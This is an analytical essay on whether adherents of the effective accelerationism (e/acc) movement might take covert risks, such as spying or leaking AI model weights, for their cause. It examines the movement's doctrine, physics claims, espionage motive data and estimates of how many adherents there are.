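# Effective accelerationism and willingness to take secret risks for a cause

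## What effective accelerationism is and what covert service would demand

Effective accelerationism (e/acc, pronounced "ee-ack") is a movement that began on Twitter in 2022. Its adherents want technology, above all artificial intelligence, to advance as fast as possible. They trust markets and competition to find good uses for inventions, oppose most regulation of AI, and mock people who want to slow things down as "decels" (decelerationists). The founders base these views on an interpretation of thermodynamics, and some of them call themselves post-humanists, meaning they believe intelligence need not stay human or biological to be worth spreading. The movement has no membership roll or officers, so an adherent is anyone who uses the label or argues for its aims.

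Nothing in that description suggests secrecy or crime, and adherents mostly post, argue, invest and build companies. But some work on AI systems that rivals and governments would like to have, and other movements with hopes for all of humanity have at times produced people who stole secrets for the cause. Whether e/acc could produce such people depends on what its adherents believe and what covert service would require of them.

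### Origins and spread

The label dates from 31 May 2022. According to Know Your Meme's *e/acc (Effective Accelerationism)*, @creatine_cycle posted "Just invented a new philosophy with the boys, nbd" and tagged three other pseudonymous accounts, @zestular (who went by "swarthy"), @BasedBeff (Beff Jezos) and @bayeslord. Swarthy replied with the name. That day Swarthy also published a newsletter of numbered points defining e/acc as ideas and practices that raise the odds of a "technocapital singularity", a runaway phase of growth in which technology and markets accelerate each other. On 10 July, Beff Jezos and Bayeslord published a longer set of principles, *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*.

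The name is a joke at the expense of effective altruism, a movement whose members try to do the most good with their money and time, and many of whom fear that advanced AI could end humanity. In a live audio conversation that the site diyhpl.us transcribed as *twitter spaces bayeslord v. pmarca* (2023), Beff Jezos recalled that the founders bonded over "ripping on" effective altruists and AI safety and decided to troll them. Bayeslord described rooms of five or ten people talking at three or four in the morning. He called the name a "joke label" for beliefs that many people already held, and thought that keeping the doctrine short and vague had left critics little to attack. He also said that a 2019 paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom had unsettled him, because he read it as a case for world government and universal surveillance. Beff Jezos spoke of gifted friends who had fallen into despair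 about AI. The founders were telling their own story to a friendly audience, so they may have made their motives sound nobler than they were. Beff Jezos conceded to The New Atlantis, for its essay *Tech Strikes Back*, that his launch announcement was a bit of a "shitpost".

For the rest of 2022 the audience stayed small. A joke flag for e/acc drew about 200 likes that June. In March 2023 a post about e/acc by the musician Grimes drew more than 760,000 views. The New Atlantis listed the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen and Garry Tan, the president of the startup incubator Y Combinator, among those interested, and reported that some of the new supporters had put "e/acc" in their profiles. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, and then took him back. Citation Needed's *Effective obfuscation* says the phrase entered the mainstream at that point,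 and Truthdig's *'Effective Accelerationism' and the Pursuit of Cosmic Utopia* credits Altman's return with giving the movement momentum. Within weeks Forbes had identified Beff Jezos as Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who once worked at Google.

Writers still use the label in late 2026. In September, Jannis Brühl's *Wie KI-Bremser und Beschleuniger sich bekämpfen* described effective altruism and accelerationism as the two Silicon Valley ideologies at odds over the dangers of AI, and judged that the altruists' fear of extinction had become mainstream. In October, *Acceleraționismul, noua religie a modernității*, a blog essay in the Romanian newspaper Adevărul, called e/acc a leading variant of one of the most influential ideologies of the age. Both writers are outside observers, so their articles show that the label still means something to newspaper readers, but not how many people still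 apply it to themselves.

### Other movements called accelerationism

The word "accelerationism" is older than effective accelerationism. According to Homeland Security Newswire's *Accelerationism and the 'Post-Labor' Dystopia*, the critical theorist Benjamin Noys took it from a 1967 science-fiction novel and used it in a 2010 book for French thinkers of the 1970s who, as he read them, wanted to push capitalism to its extreme. Most later versions derive from the British philosopher Nick Land, who regards capitalism as a self-driving process that remakes society whether or not anyone wants it to. By 2022 Twitter already had left-wing, right-wing and "unconditional" accelerationists, and the unconditional ones thought it was pointless to try to steer the process.

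E/acc borrows from Land the idea that capitalism is a form of intelligence, for which Beff Jezos and Bayeslord credit him in a footnote. But Land's writing dwells on the dissolution of the human, while the e/acc founders promise growth, abundant energy and a civilisation that spreads to the stars. They also think that people can change the outcome. Swarthy's newsletter denied that e/acc was right-wing accelerationism under a new name and declared that "HUMANS HAVE AGENCY RIGHT NOW". This belief in agency matters here because someone who thinks the process needs no help has no reason to take risks for it.

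Neo-Nazis also use the word "accelerationism", for a strategy of violent attacks meant to hasten the collapse of society so that a racist order can replace it. Such groups are still active. *From Active Clubs to 'Acceleration Clubs'* (Global Network on Extremism and Technology, 2026) concerns neo-Nazi accelerationists who are adapting the model of the Active Clubs, far-right groups that train together in combat sports. They have little in common with e/acc besides the name. Andreessen drew a similar distinction in the 2023 conversation, when he said that most accelerationists on the left or right want to speed things up in order to break them, whereas he wanted more growth. Confusing the two movements would seriously distort an inquiry into secret risk-taking, because some neo-Nazi accelerationists have plotted in secret and gone to prison for it, and their record is not evidence of what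 e/acc supporters would do.

### What counts as covert service

Covert service is secret action for a cause or its agent that is sustained or repeated, breaches law or duty, and would lead to prison or disgrace if discovered. The case of Walter Kendall Myers, a State Department officer, meets every part of this definition. He and his wife Gwendolyn spied for Cuba for three decades out of commitment to its revolution, and took no money for it.

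Most of what adherents do for e/acc lacks one or more of these parts. Posting under a false name is secret, but it breaks no law or duty, and its purpose is to reach as many people as possible. Beff Jezos gives this reason for founding the movement in AlphaGrowth's *e/acc explained by @BasedBeffJezos*, where he says that "memes are upstream of capital and technology", so whoever shapes the culture shapes what people buy and vote for. Lobbying may be private, but it is legal, and a lobbyist whose meetings become public loses little. Open civil disobedience breaks the law, but the protester acts in public and treats the arrest as part of the argument.

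Whistleblowing and leaking come closer to covert service. A whistleblower may break a duty of confidence and hide from an employer for months, but hands the material to a regulator, a court or the press so that others can judge it. Covert service has the opposite aim, since the agent's side gains only while nobody else knows. A single leak on ideological grounds falls between whistleblowing and covert service. If an engineer secretly published a model's weights, the trained parameters that let anyone run it, the act would be secret, unlawful and done for a cause, but it would be over in an afternoon. It would become covert service if the engineer stayed in the job and did it again, or spent years lying to hide the first breach. One speaker in the 2023 conversation called a leak of weights "amazing" and wanted more such leaks. Praising a leak carries none of the risk of leaking, so it should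 not count as readiness to leak.

Stealing secrets for money also involves secrecy, a breach and a penalty, but not a cause. Real cases are seldom this clear, because people who steal secrets often have several motives at once, and researchers have studied how to classify them.

### Why people spy

Intelligence services commonly use the acronym MICE for the motives that lead people to spy, which are money, ideology, compromise or coercion, and ego. Charney (2014), in *The Psychology of Espionage*, traces the acronym to the memoir of Stanislav Levchenko, a KGB major who defected to the United States in 1979, and regards it as a more or less common-sense list. Conviction, a belief in a cause strong enough that a person acts on it without pay or threat, belongs under ideology.

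*The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans* (Herbig, 2017), written for the US Defense Department's personnel security centre, is the fullest public count of American espionage cases. It covers 209 Americans who began espionage or related offences between 1947 and 2015, including people who defected, died or struck a bargain before conviction, if the evidence against them was clear. Coders used published sources to assign each person one main motive. The category closest to ideology is "divided loyalties", a commitment to another country or cause that the person puts before the United States.

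| Main motive | Began 1947–1979 (68 people) | Began 1980–1989 (74) | Began 1990–2015 (67) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | 30 (44%) | 47 (63%) | 25 (37%) |
| Divided loyalties | 15 (22%) | 13 (18%) | 24 (35%) |
| Disgruntlement | 12 | 5 | 10 |
| Ingratiation | 5 | 7 | 7 |
| Coercion | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Thrills or recognition | 1 | 2 | 1 |

Over the whole period, 52 people, a quarter of the total, acted mainly from divided loyalties, and 102 acted mainly for money. Only 20 of the 52 had no other motive. The share acting from divided loyalties rose after 1990, probably mostly for reasons other than a revival of belief. Herbig attributes the rise in part to the larger number of people with foreign ties in sensitive jobs, and in part to her own decision to count more kinds of offence, such as leaks and breaches of export control. Of the 30 people since 1990 who showed any trace of divided loyalties,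 17 were naturalised citizens. History News Network's *A Spy's Motivation*, which summarised an earlier study of hers, described the typical case as a naturalised American with roots in a foreign land. Ben-Ami Kadish, an engineer at an army arsenal who had grown up in British Palestine, lent secret documents to an Israeli handler for six years. He later told the judge that he had thought he was helping Israel without harming the United States. This kind of loyalty is to a country, whereas e/acc is a doctrine with no homeland.

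The coding of motives is also shaky. According to the Los Angeles Times article *A new style of turncoat*, Herbig's earlier edition found that 57 percent of people who had begun spying since 1990 did so solely from divided loyalties. In the 2017 edition, the figure is nine of 67, or 13 percent. New cases cannot explain the drop, because only 36 people joined the database between the two editions. At least 31 of the 67 were therefore already in it, and 57 percent of 31 is about 18 people, twice the nine in the 2017 edition. Coders almost certainly reclassified some of the same spies. Herbig calls the ranking of motives a subjective judgment.

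Payment is easier to establish than motive. Herbig found that 94 of 209 offenders received nothing. About half of the 94 were caught before they could hand anything over. Another 24 took no money because they acted from ideology or loyalty to another country. These 24 are the closest match to covert service out of conviction, and even with those loyal to another country included, they make up roughly one in nine of all the offenders over nearly seventy years. They may be under-represented, since spies who take no money have no unexplained wealth to give them away. Of the 66 people in the latest group whose sentences Herbig recorded, only three avoided prison, though 28 served terms of under five years.

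Her count begins in 1947, so it omits the period when ideological spying was most common. According to *The Big Breach* in War on the Rocks, faith in Communism as the way to a better life for everyone led hundreds of Americans to spy for Moscow between the 1930s and the end of the Second World War, but such spies later became rare. This precedent is a reason to take the question about e/acc seriously. Those Americans had joined a movement that had a theory of history and promised to benefit everyone, and many of them had no ties to Russia by birth. A foreign state with a professional intelligence service was also ready to receive what they took.

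Even so, spying is extremely rare. Taylor and Snow (1997) estimate in *Cold War Spies* that fewer than one in 100,000 people with access to classified information ever commit treason. At that rate, we would expect fewer than 0.01 cases among a thousand adherents with access to valuable secrets. To expect even one, we would have to believe that e/acc raises the ordinary rate more than a hundredfold, or that it attracts people who were already far more willing to spy than most.

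### The argument in five premises

The claim that e/acc could produce covert servants rests on five premises:

1. The doctrine gives its adherents a reason to sacrifice something for it.
2. There are enough sincere adherents, and some of them have access, a position that gives a person secrets, systems or decisions worth having.
3. The joking style of the movement does not empty the belief behind it.
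4. Material interest does not pull the other way.
5. The cause needs something that its adherents cannot get openly.

The claims about doctrine and joking both concern motive, and they can fail together. If adherents treat the whole thing as a game, it hardly matters what the founders' notes would demand of a believer. The claim about material interest is the most likely to hold for some people and fail for others, because a founder with shares in an AI company and a junior engineer with none stand to lose very different things. The claim about numbers and access matters less than it first seems, since one well-placed person can do great harm, although the base rate for treason is a reason to doubt that a small group will include such a person.

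The premise that the cause needs secret action is the easiest to overlook. Most studies of spies take it for granted, because a hostile state always wants secrets that it cannot get openly. E/acc has no state of its own. Its adherents want to prevent new laws and to see model weights published and power plants and data centres built, and they can pursue most of that by voting, investing, publishing and lobbying. The argument holds only if they have some remaining goal that these methods cannot achieve and a secret breach could.

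## Whether the doctrine asks anyone to make a sacrifice

The argument holds only if the doctrine gives its adherents a reason to sacrifice something for it. The founders' fullest statement is the *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* of July 2022, which Beff Jezos and Bayeslord introduced as "quickly put together point-form notes". They do not call on anyone in it to break a law, keep a secret or accept a punishment. They want readers to understand a process, have "faith" in it and help it along. Their most demanding suggestion is to work on technologies that would move intelligence out of biological bodies. An adherent would have to infer any duty of covert service from the text's claims about physics.

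### The argument of the *Notes*

The founders begin with "dissipative adaptation", an idea they credit to the physicist Jeremy England. On their account, matter rearranges itself to extract energy from its surroundings and use it to preserve and copy its own pattern. Entropy is roughly a measure of how many microscopic arrangements a system could be in, and it rises when free energy, the energy that can do work, turns into waste heat. They conclude that the universe "exponentially favors" futures in which matter captures more free energy and turns more of it into entropy. On this view, evolution is a special case, because many copies of an organism use up energy faster than one does.

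The founders treat intelligence as the same process as evolution on a shorter timescale. Evolution adapts a species over generations, but an intelligent animal can notice a useful pattern and exploit it within its own lifetime. They see companies and states as "meta-organisms" above the individual, which compete for resources. They call capitalism "a form of intelligence" because it tends to send those resources to the organisations most useful to civilisation as a whole. In their view, a market finds uses for things somewhat as an animal finds food.

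This picture leads them to favor high variance, meaning a wide range of experiments, and to distrust control from the top. They argue that regulators see only part of a chaotic system and have crude models of what their rules will do. Even total surveillance would not help much, because officials would still be limited to models that humans can understand. Hierarchies also fail when the people at the top are corrupt or when information degrades on its way up. Regulation slows adaptation by narrowing the range of experiments.

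The founders also draw a purpose from all this. After calling capitalism a form of intelligence, they say e/acc's goal is to help the whole adaptive process accelerate. Later they write that it aims to follow the "will of the universe", by which they mean a thermodynamic bias towards larger and smarter civilisations. E/acc has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate", and "parts of e/acc", including Beff Jezos, are post-humanists. They reason that most free energy lies beyond the solar system and that intelligence will have to run on something other than biology to reach it. They compare loyalty to the human form with the old belief that the sun goes round the earth.

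The winners might be "zombies", highly intelligent machines with no inner life. The founders reply that conscious minds would outcompete such machines, but they offer no evidence for this. If consciousness turned out to be a disadvantage, the process they want to speed up would favour a universe in which nobody experienced anything.

### England's inequality

The physics in the *Notes* has a respectable source. England (2013), in *Statistical physics of self-replication*, derived the least entropy that anything must produce in order to copy itself:

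βΔq + Δsᵢₙₜ ≥ ln(g/δ)

- β is the inverse of the temperature of the surroundings, in units that turn heat into entropy.
- Δq is the average heat released into the surroundings when one new copy forms.
- Δsᵢₙₜ is the change in entropy inside the system when that copy forms out of its ingredients.
- g is the rate at which a replicator makes copies of itself.
- δ is the rate at which a new copy falls apart into exactly the ingredients that formed it.
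- ln is the natural logarithm.

The left side is the total entropy produced in making one copy. Its minimum rises as copying outpaces decay by more, because such growth is harder to reverse. A replicator that copies itself a thousand times as fast as it decays must produce at least 6.9 units of entropy per copy. At a million times as fast, the minimum is 13.8.

Using the bound, England calculated that an RNA molecule that doubles in an hour and lasts about four years must release at least 7 kilocalories of heat per mole. The measured value is around 10. DNA lasts some 30 million years, so the same reaction at the same speed would have to release at least 16, which is more than it does. He also estimated that a dividing *E. coli* cell gives off less than six times the minimum heat.

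The inequality sets a minimum on the heat a replicator gives off when it copies itself, but it does not imply that giving off more heat produces more growth. Two of England's remarks fit badly with the founders' reading, since neither suggests a bias towards "greater and smarter civilizations". He pointed out that a replicator can succeed by being simpler and falling apart more readily, because that lowers the heat it must give off to grow. He also thought that, as far as this law is concerned, *E. coli* might grow dramatically faster while giving off the same heat.

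The founders' word "exponentially" does have a basis. England's starting point was a law relating the probability of a microscopic change to that of its exact reversal. In a system without outside driving, a change that releases heat Q is e^(βQ) times as likely as its reversal. Applying this to two possible outcomes, A and B, from the same starting point gives:

P(start→A) / P(start→B) = e^(β(Q_A − Q_B)) × P(A→start) / P(B→start)

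The exponential term favours whichever outcome releases more heat, but the last term can cancel it. A sheet of paper would release far more heat by burning than by lying in a drawer, yet it can lie there for a century. The chance that smoke and ash will turn back into paper is so small that it cancels the exponential term. Releasing more heat therefore makes one outcome more likely than another only if the two are about equally easy to reverse.

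England's later work is closer to what the founders had in mind. In *Statistical Physics of Adaptation* (2014), he and two colleagues argued that systems driven by an outside energy source should tend to pass through organised states that absorb and dissipate that energy reliably. They called this adaptation and stressed that it did not depend on self-replication or natural selection. In this sense, a clump of particles can be adapted, or well matched to its energy source, without any intelligence. The founders themselves added the steps from there to minds, markets and starships.

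Some physicists also think England's generalised second law is unnecessary, because the traditional treatment of open systems already covers the same ground (*Thermodynamics and the Origin of Life*, 2022). Kolchinsky makes a stronger objection in *Thermodynamic dissipation does not bound replicator growth and decay rates* (2024). He extends England's bound to a population of n replicators, where it becomes σ ≥ ln(g/δ) + ln n, and σ is the entropy produced in making one replicator. Because σ is finite and ln n grows without limit, a large enough population must violate the bound. He concludes that nothing can both copy itself and revert to its ingredients at fixed rates per individual.

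Real organisms die and decay into waste instead, a separate process with no universal link to the thermodynamics of growth. *E. coli* cells die at a rate of about five in ten thousand per generation. Putting that rate into the formula gives a minimum entropy of 7.6 units, while England estimates that a dividing cell produces about 330 billion. His minimum came within a factor of six of that estimate only because he used the probability that every peptide bond in the cell breaks, an event nobody observes. Kolchinsky accepts England's general method but rejects this application of it. His objection matters for e/acc because the *Notes* rely on a universal law linking energy use to success, and such a law may not exist even for bacteria.

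### Fisher's theorem

For the claim that variance is good, the founders turn to the statistician Ronald Fisher, who published his fundamental theorem of natural selection in 1930. They state it as a rule that average fitness changes in proportion to the variance in fitness. In modern terms, it can be written as:

dm̄/dt (from natural selection) = V

Here m̄ is the population's average fitness, the average rate at which its members multiply, and dm̄/dt is how fast that average changes. V is the genetic variance in fitness, which measures how much members differ in their inherited growth rates. Suppose two strains of bacteria are equally common, and one grows by 1 percent an hour and the other by 3 percent. The average is 2 percent and the variance is 0.0001, so selection raises the average by 0.01 percentage points an hour. As the faster strain takes over, the variance shrinks and the average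 stops rising. The founders are right that a population without variation cannot adapt by selection.

The theorem is narrower than their use of it. The geneticist George Price made clear in 1972 that it covers only the part of the change in fitness that comes from natural selection, so average fitness can still fall if the environment gets worse. Fitness here means the rate of multiplication, so a virus can be very fit. Business methods spread through imitation, hiring and takeovers, and the theorem applies to them only as far as this resembles inheritance.

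Variation also includes failures, but a population still benefits from it because most failures kill only the individuals that carry them. People who fear advanced AI think one failure could kill everyone, and Fisher's theorem cannot settle whether they are right.

### From a fact about the universe to a duty

Even if the founders have the science right, a believer would still have to accept that people ought to help whatever the universe favours, that one person's help makes a difference, that the difference is worth prison, and that acting secretly under someone's direction is an acceptable way to help. Any of these claims could be false even if the others were true.

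Even if the universe favours something, it doesn't follow that people ought to help it. Philosophers usually trace this problem to David Hume, who observed in the eighteenth century that no statement about how things are can by itself establish how they ought to be. England's inequality contains rates and quantities of heat, and Fisher's theorem contains rates and variances, but neither contains a claim about what is good. A reader's comment beneath the *Notes* made the same point with a story about a doctor who declines to treat a woman's cancer on the grounds that the universe wills her nutrients to return to the soil.

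An adherent can answer that nobody has to approve of everything nature does. On this view, life and intelligence are valuable, so people should spread them and fight cancers and viruses that threaten them. This is a coherent moral view, but it now rests on the judgement that intelligence is valuable, because thermodynamics only predicts how things are likely to go. The founders come close to admitting this. They call life a "very special state of matter", and their objection to staying in human form applies if "one seeks to increase the amount of intelligence in the universe". Such advice gives a reason to act only to people who already want that goal, and they may stop wanting it when it requires a greater sacrifice.

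Mother Jones reports that fans of e/acc see faster profit-driven innovation as a moral good, but someone can firmly believe a goal is good without thinking anyone has a duty to sacrifice for it. Most people think it is good to give a kidney to a stranger, for example, but few think anyone must.

Posthumanism could weaken a person's restraint, because someone with no special loyalty to the human species may be less troubled by a risk to it. But it also gives them little to make a sacrifice for. People who go to prison for a cause usually do it for comrades, a nation or victims they can picture, not for a future intelligence of unknown form. Only some adherents are posthumanists, so the belief is more likely to explain one unusual person's actions than a wider pattern.

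### What one person's sacrifice adds

The doctrine is at its weakest on whether one person's help makes a difference. In *E/acc rising*, the essayist Santiago Cortés quotes the claim in the movement's manifesto that the engine of technocapitalism "cannot be stopped". If that is literally true and the date is also fixed, an adherent's sacrifice, such as going to prison, does not change the outcome.

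Most adherents presumably hold a looser view, that the outcome is coming but people can speed it up. This fits Swarthy's insistence on human agency and the founders' stated goal of helping the process accelerate. If, for illustration, the technocapital singularity were 20 years away and 100,000 equally able people were working towards it, losing one of them would delay it by about 20 years divided by 100,000, or an hour and three-quarters. A secret act that contributed as much as the entire careers of a thousand such people would bring it forward by about 73 days.

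Whether bringing AI forward by an hour and three-quarters, or by 73 days, justifies a prison sentence depends on how many lives the time would save. Roughly 60 million people die each year, or about 6,800 an hour. If the AI could prevent one death in a hundred, having it an hour and three-quarters sooner would save about 120 lives, and having it 73 days sooner would save about 120,000. An adherent who believed these figures and cared only about the total could consider prison justified, so the calculation does not prove that sacrifice is irrational.

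An adherent who justified taking a secret risk for the cause would have to leave out several considerations. An engineer can contribute lawfully without any risk, and prison would end that work, so the secret act has to add more than the work it endangers. Another laboratory might make the same discovery a few months later, in which case the act only brings it forward by those months. Getting caught might also set the cause back, since a criminal case would give supporters of regulation an argument. And if faster AI adds even a small chance of catastrophe, the expected deaths could exceed the lives saved.

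### The comparison with Marxism

Marxists also believed that history was moving toward their goal. In the *Communist Manifesto*, Marx and Engels called the fall of the bourgeoisie and the victory of the proletariat "equally inevitable". Yet many thousands of Communists accepted prison, exile or death, and hundreds of Americans spied for the Soviet Union. Believing that an outcome is inevitable may not keep adherents of e/acc from making sacrifices for it either.

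Marx wrote in the preface to *Capital* that a society cannot skip the stages of its development but can "shorten and lessen the birth-pangs". A revolutionary could therefore believe that victory was certain and that effort would still spare millions of people years of misery. Believing that victory was inevitable may even have made sacrifice easier, because a prisoner could take comfort in being sure that his cause would win. Adherents of e/acc could reason the same way, which is a serious objection to the view that their doctrine rules out sacrifice.

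The best reply is that Communists took risks for reasons other than a belief in inevitability. They could see poverty and fascism around them, and they belonged to a party that expected service and honoured those who gave it. A state that claimed to embody the cause was also under threat and could use what they stole. E/acc offers very little of this. It has no party or homeland, and it mocks its enemies, the "decels", more than it fears them. It complains mostly that benefits nobody has yet received are being delayed.

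The reply shows that a doctrine with a Marxist-sounding theory of history need not produce Marxist levels of sacrifice. A person could still feel strongly enough about e/acc to make such sacrifices by finding elsewhere what the doctrine lacks. A close group of friends can take the place of a party, and a relative dying of a disease that AI might cure can take the place of the oppressed class.

### Distrust of control and secret instructions

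Covert agents usually take instructions from a handler, who decides what is wanted. The agent sees only a small part of the operation, and neither can openly check what the other reports. This closely resembles the top-down control that the *Notes* condemn. The handler works from partial information, which degrades as it passes along a secret chain, and the agent has no protection against what the founders call "corruption of root nodes", meaning bad leadership at the top. So an adherent who took these arguments seriously should be a reluctant and disobedient agent.

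The conflict is sharpest when a government gives the instructions. The founders argue that central control fails even with complete surveillance, and their example is a "CCP-style panopticon", a reference to the Chinese Communist Party. Anyone who spied for Beijing in the name of e/acc would be strengthening the kind of system that the doctrine considers a failure.

The founders do not reject all hierarchy. They count "hierarchies of information propagation and control" as part of a civilisation's intelligence, as long as these keep adapting, and they treat companies as organisms that ought to compete. Adherents can therefore obey managers and keep trade secrets without any obvious inconsistency, and a request from a company or a circle of friends would trouble them less than one from a state. Decentralism would not conflict at all with an act that someone planned alone, or with one that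 spread a closely held technology among more competitors. Whether adherents would accept a particular request depends on more than doctrine, but the doctrine makes it hard to justify obeying a spy service and does not rule out a breach of confidence by someone acting alone.

### "Accelerate or die"

The *Notes* are written in the language of a physics seminar, which would move few people to risk prison. Other e/acc slogans have more force. In December 2023 Roose, in *The Automation Race*, described hundreds of AI enthusiasts dancing in a San Francisco nightclub under a large banner that began with the word "Accelerate". According to Techdirt's *Effective Accelerationism Is Just Technological Authoritarianism With A Smile*, the movement presents humanity with a choice, "accelerate or die", and dismisses those who question it as "decels" or "doomers". Techdirt is hostile to the movement, but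 it is right about what the slogan implies. If the alternative to acceleration is death, then slowing down is an emergency, and people excuse things in emergencies that they would otherwise condemn.

Marc Andreessen made the clearest statement of the moral case in his "Techno-Optimist Manifesto", published on 16 October 2023. Like the founders, he describes markets and technology as a process that drives itself. Fortune (2023) quotes his line that the "techno-capital machine" never ends but "spirals continuously upward". He says more than the founders do about what people would gain. According to TechRadar's *Quote of the day by Netscape founder Marc Andreessen*, he lists car crashes, pandemics and wartime friendly fire among the common causes of death that AI could fix.

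He then draws a conclusion that does not appear in the *Notes*. 404 Media reported that he wrote that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives" and described deaths that AI could have prevented, if people had not stopped it from being built, as "a form of murder".

Most people accept that a doctor may break a confidence, or a passer-by may break down a door, to prevent a murder, and some think they must. An engineer who took this passage literally, and sincerely believed that a cautious company or government was committing murder by delay, could feel the same about breaking a contract or a secrecy law. No other passage in e/acc's literature supports such a breach so directly.

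The argument depends on stretching the word "murder". A murderer intends to kill, while a regulator who delays a product usually intends to prevent harm, and nobody can name the people whom an unbuilt system would have saved. The accusation is also too broad. If withholding a possible rescue is murder, then so is spending money on a bigger house instead of on medical research, or choosing not to invest in an AI start-up. Andreessen also counts only the deaths that AI would prevent, without subtracting those it might cause, which are what the two sides disagree about.

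Andreessen's claim that delay causes deaths does not by itself lead to secret action. He published it under his own name, for a wide audience, in an argument against regulation. If delay does cause deaths on a large scale, changing the law would save far more lives than any single theft, and the obvious ways to change it are persuasion and lobbying. A writer at 404 Media objected that Andreessen was attacking a strawman, since most reasonable people like technology. Readers who agree with that objection will see little emergency in his manifesto, though others may.

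### Restatements up to 2026

Andreessen's version also made human beings the doctrine's beneficiaries again. The founders wrote of intelligence leaving biology behind, while Andreessen wrote of "joined human and machine intelligence" in a passage on medicine that Axios quotes. This version has lasted. On 1 January 2026 his firm, Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), shared again a 2023 conversation about the manifesto, *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto with Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz* (Horowitz and Andreessen, 2023), which discusses how technology can improve the quality of life and support marginalised communities.

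Guillaume Verdon, the physicist behind Beff Jezos, has since defended e/acc on more political ground. In *Who Controls AI Acceleration?* (2026), a debate that a16z posted on 9 April 2026, he and Vitalik Buterin, the founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, discussed whether anyone can or should steer AI progress, the danger of concentrated power, and how open source and decentralisation affect who benefits. Buterin represented d/acc, a rival position that favours more careful acceleration to avoid concentrated power and loss of control. The show notes for a16z crypto's *Vitalik Buterin vs Beff Jezos* still define e/acc as the case for pushing progress forward as fast as possible. These descriptions are the host's rather than Verdon's, so they are weak evidence that he has given up any of the original claims. They do show that the argument had moved from thermodynamics to power and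 still included the demand for speed.

A doctrine about power could be better at moving people to act than one about the will of the universe, though it may be milder. Few people would go to prison to help the universe produce entropy. More might do so to stop a handful of companies or governments from controlling a technology that everyone will depend on, because that gives them an opponent and something to lose. Their motive would be closer to a leaker's than a spy's, and it would not be unique to e/acc, since many people who want AI to slow down also fear concentrated power.

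## How many adherents there are

Nobody can say how many people belong to e/acc, because it has no formal membership. The American communist party of the 1940s could count its members because they paid dues and met in branches, but e/acc adherents take no oath, pay nothing and report to no officer. Observers also disagree about whether e/acc has a leader. Santiago Cortés notes that it calls itself leaderless, while Pirate Wires' *Thot Police* (2023), which defended Beff Jezos the day after Forbes unmasked him, describes him as the "unofficial leader" of a "pro-technology meme community".

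Any total also depends on who counts as an adherent. A count of everyone who argues for faster AI would include legislators and investors who have never used the label, while a count of only those who use the label would exclude them and include people who put "e/acc" in a profile as a joke.

It is more useful to look separately at four groups: people who follow the main account, people who put "e/acc" in their profiles, people who go to events or write for the cause, and people whose jobs give them access. These groups overlap but are not neatly nested. An engineer at an AI company might agree with all of the founders' *Notes* without following anyone or saying so in public. Someone who meant to act in secret would have a good reason to delete the label, so the adherents most relevant to this report may be the hardest to identify.

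### Followers of the main account

On 2 December 2023 Pirate Wires put the following of the Beff Jezos account at 50,000. Cortés, writing soon after the Forbes story, gave 67,100. Rounding may explain some of the difference, but the account probably grew quickly, since Forbes had just identified the person behind it. People who followed for that reason were not necessarily adherents, and some were probably reporters, critics or people drawn by the controversy.

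According to Pirate Wires, Forbes described Verdon's account as leading a movement that was "sweeping Silicon Valley". But Pirate Wires argued that he had too little influence to deserve exposure, citing the account's 50,000 followers and his early-stage start-up.

Some followers may also be fake or inactive accounts. PinkNews' *Elon Musk has millions of Twitter followers* (2023) covered an analysis of Musk's account, which is far larger than Beff Jezos's. Slightly fewer than 50 million of Musk's followers had four or more digits in their handles, a trait that researchers associate with fake accounts. Only about 453,000, or 0.3 percent, paid for a subscription. The analyst thought the most likely explanation was a mixture of fake accounts, abandoned accounts and "lurkers", who read but never post. Lurkers could still be sincere adherents, so a lack of posts does not rule a follower out. Musk's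 proportions can't be applied to Beff Jezos's followers, because very famous accounts attract more automated followers.

Ordinary accounts lose readers too, as followers stop using the site. In Birchtree's *Subscriber rot*, a blogger checked his 4,177 followers on Mastodon, a smaller social network, and found that only 1,263, or 30 percent, had used it in the past month. If the same share of Beff Jezos's 67,100 followers were active, that account would have about 20,000 active followers. The blogger did not know whether his own figure was typical, and he suspected that many of his followers had tried Mastodon after leaving Twitter and then given up on it. The 20,000 is therefore only an illustration of how far the number of active followers can fall below the total.

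The follower count can also fall without anyone changing their mind, because X (formerly Twitter) removes locked accounts from follower totals, according to its *Following FAQs*. A drop could mean that adherents had left the movement or that X had locked a batch of fake accounts.

The only published count is still of followers. That figure, 50,000, is better treated as the size of one man's audience at the end of 2023 than as the size of the movement, because the audience included opponents and excluded adherents who learned about e/acc from podcasts, friends or other accounts.

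### People with the label in their profiles

Putting "e/acc" in a profile is a stronger sign of support than following an account, because other people can see it, but the published evidence on how many people do so consists of impressions. Daniel Bashir, an engineer and an editor at the AI research publication The Gradient, told Cortés in late 2023 that he had noticed the label on more and more profiles in the previous few months. He thought e/acc had grown from "a fairly small subculture to one with a very loud voice". That doesn't show how many adherents there are, because a few hundred people who post on Twitter all day can be louder than many thousands who do not.

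Cortés looked at the profiles and found many of the expected well-connected Silicon Valley users, and many more "regular users" who perhaps hoped to be associated with investors such as Andreessen. Ruby Justice Thelot, who teaches design and media theory, compared such labels to naming one's university in a profile, because people want others to connect them with something admirable. On this account, people use the label as much to associate themselves with those they admire as to state their beliefs.

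Searching for the label would not produce an accurate count either. Cortés found at least seven sub-labels, each with its own variation on the doctrine. A search for "e/acc" alone could miss people who used only a sub-label. Searching for every sub-label would pick up people who had invented one to make fun of the rest, as well as critics who mention the term to attack it.

The one poll of effective accelerationists asked about their politics, not their numbers. The New Atlantis reports that answers to the Twitter poll split roughly evenly between left and right, but does not give the number of respondents. The magazine called the poll informal but thought it might mean something because the movement was so close-knit and online. Anyone who saw the poll could answer it, including opponents, and a choice between left and right reveals little about people who reject both. Still, the even split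 suggests that nobody can estimate the size of e/acc from the size of a political party or faction. The result may also be out of date, because the poll predates the 2024 election and the alliances that followed.

### People who attend events or write

The closest thing to a headcount is the crowd of hundreds at "Keep AI Open", a party that Roose described in December 2023 as "a coming-out bash of sorts" for the movement. Going to a party for a cause takes slightly more effort than editing a profile. The dancers were mostly young and mostly male.

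Even this is a poor measure of belief. Grimes played a DJ set and an AI start-up handed out promotional fliers, so some guests may have come for the music or to meet investors. The crowd also came from one city, and adherents elsewhere could not easily attend. The party is evidence that e/acc could gather a few hundred sympathisers in San Francisco when interest was near its height, but not that the same people would have come again without Grimes.

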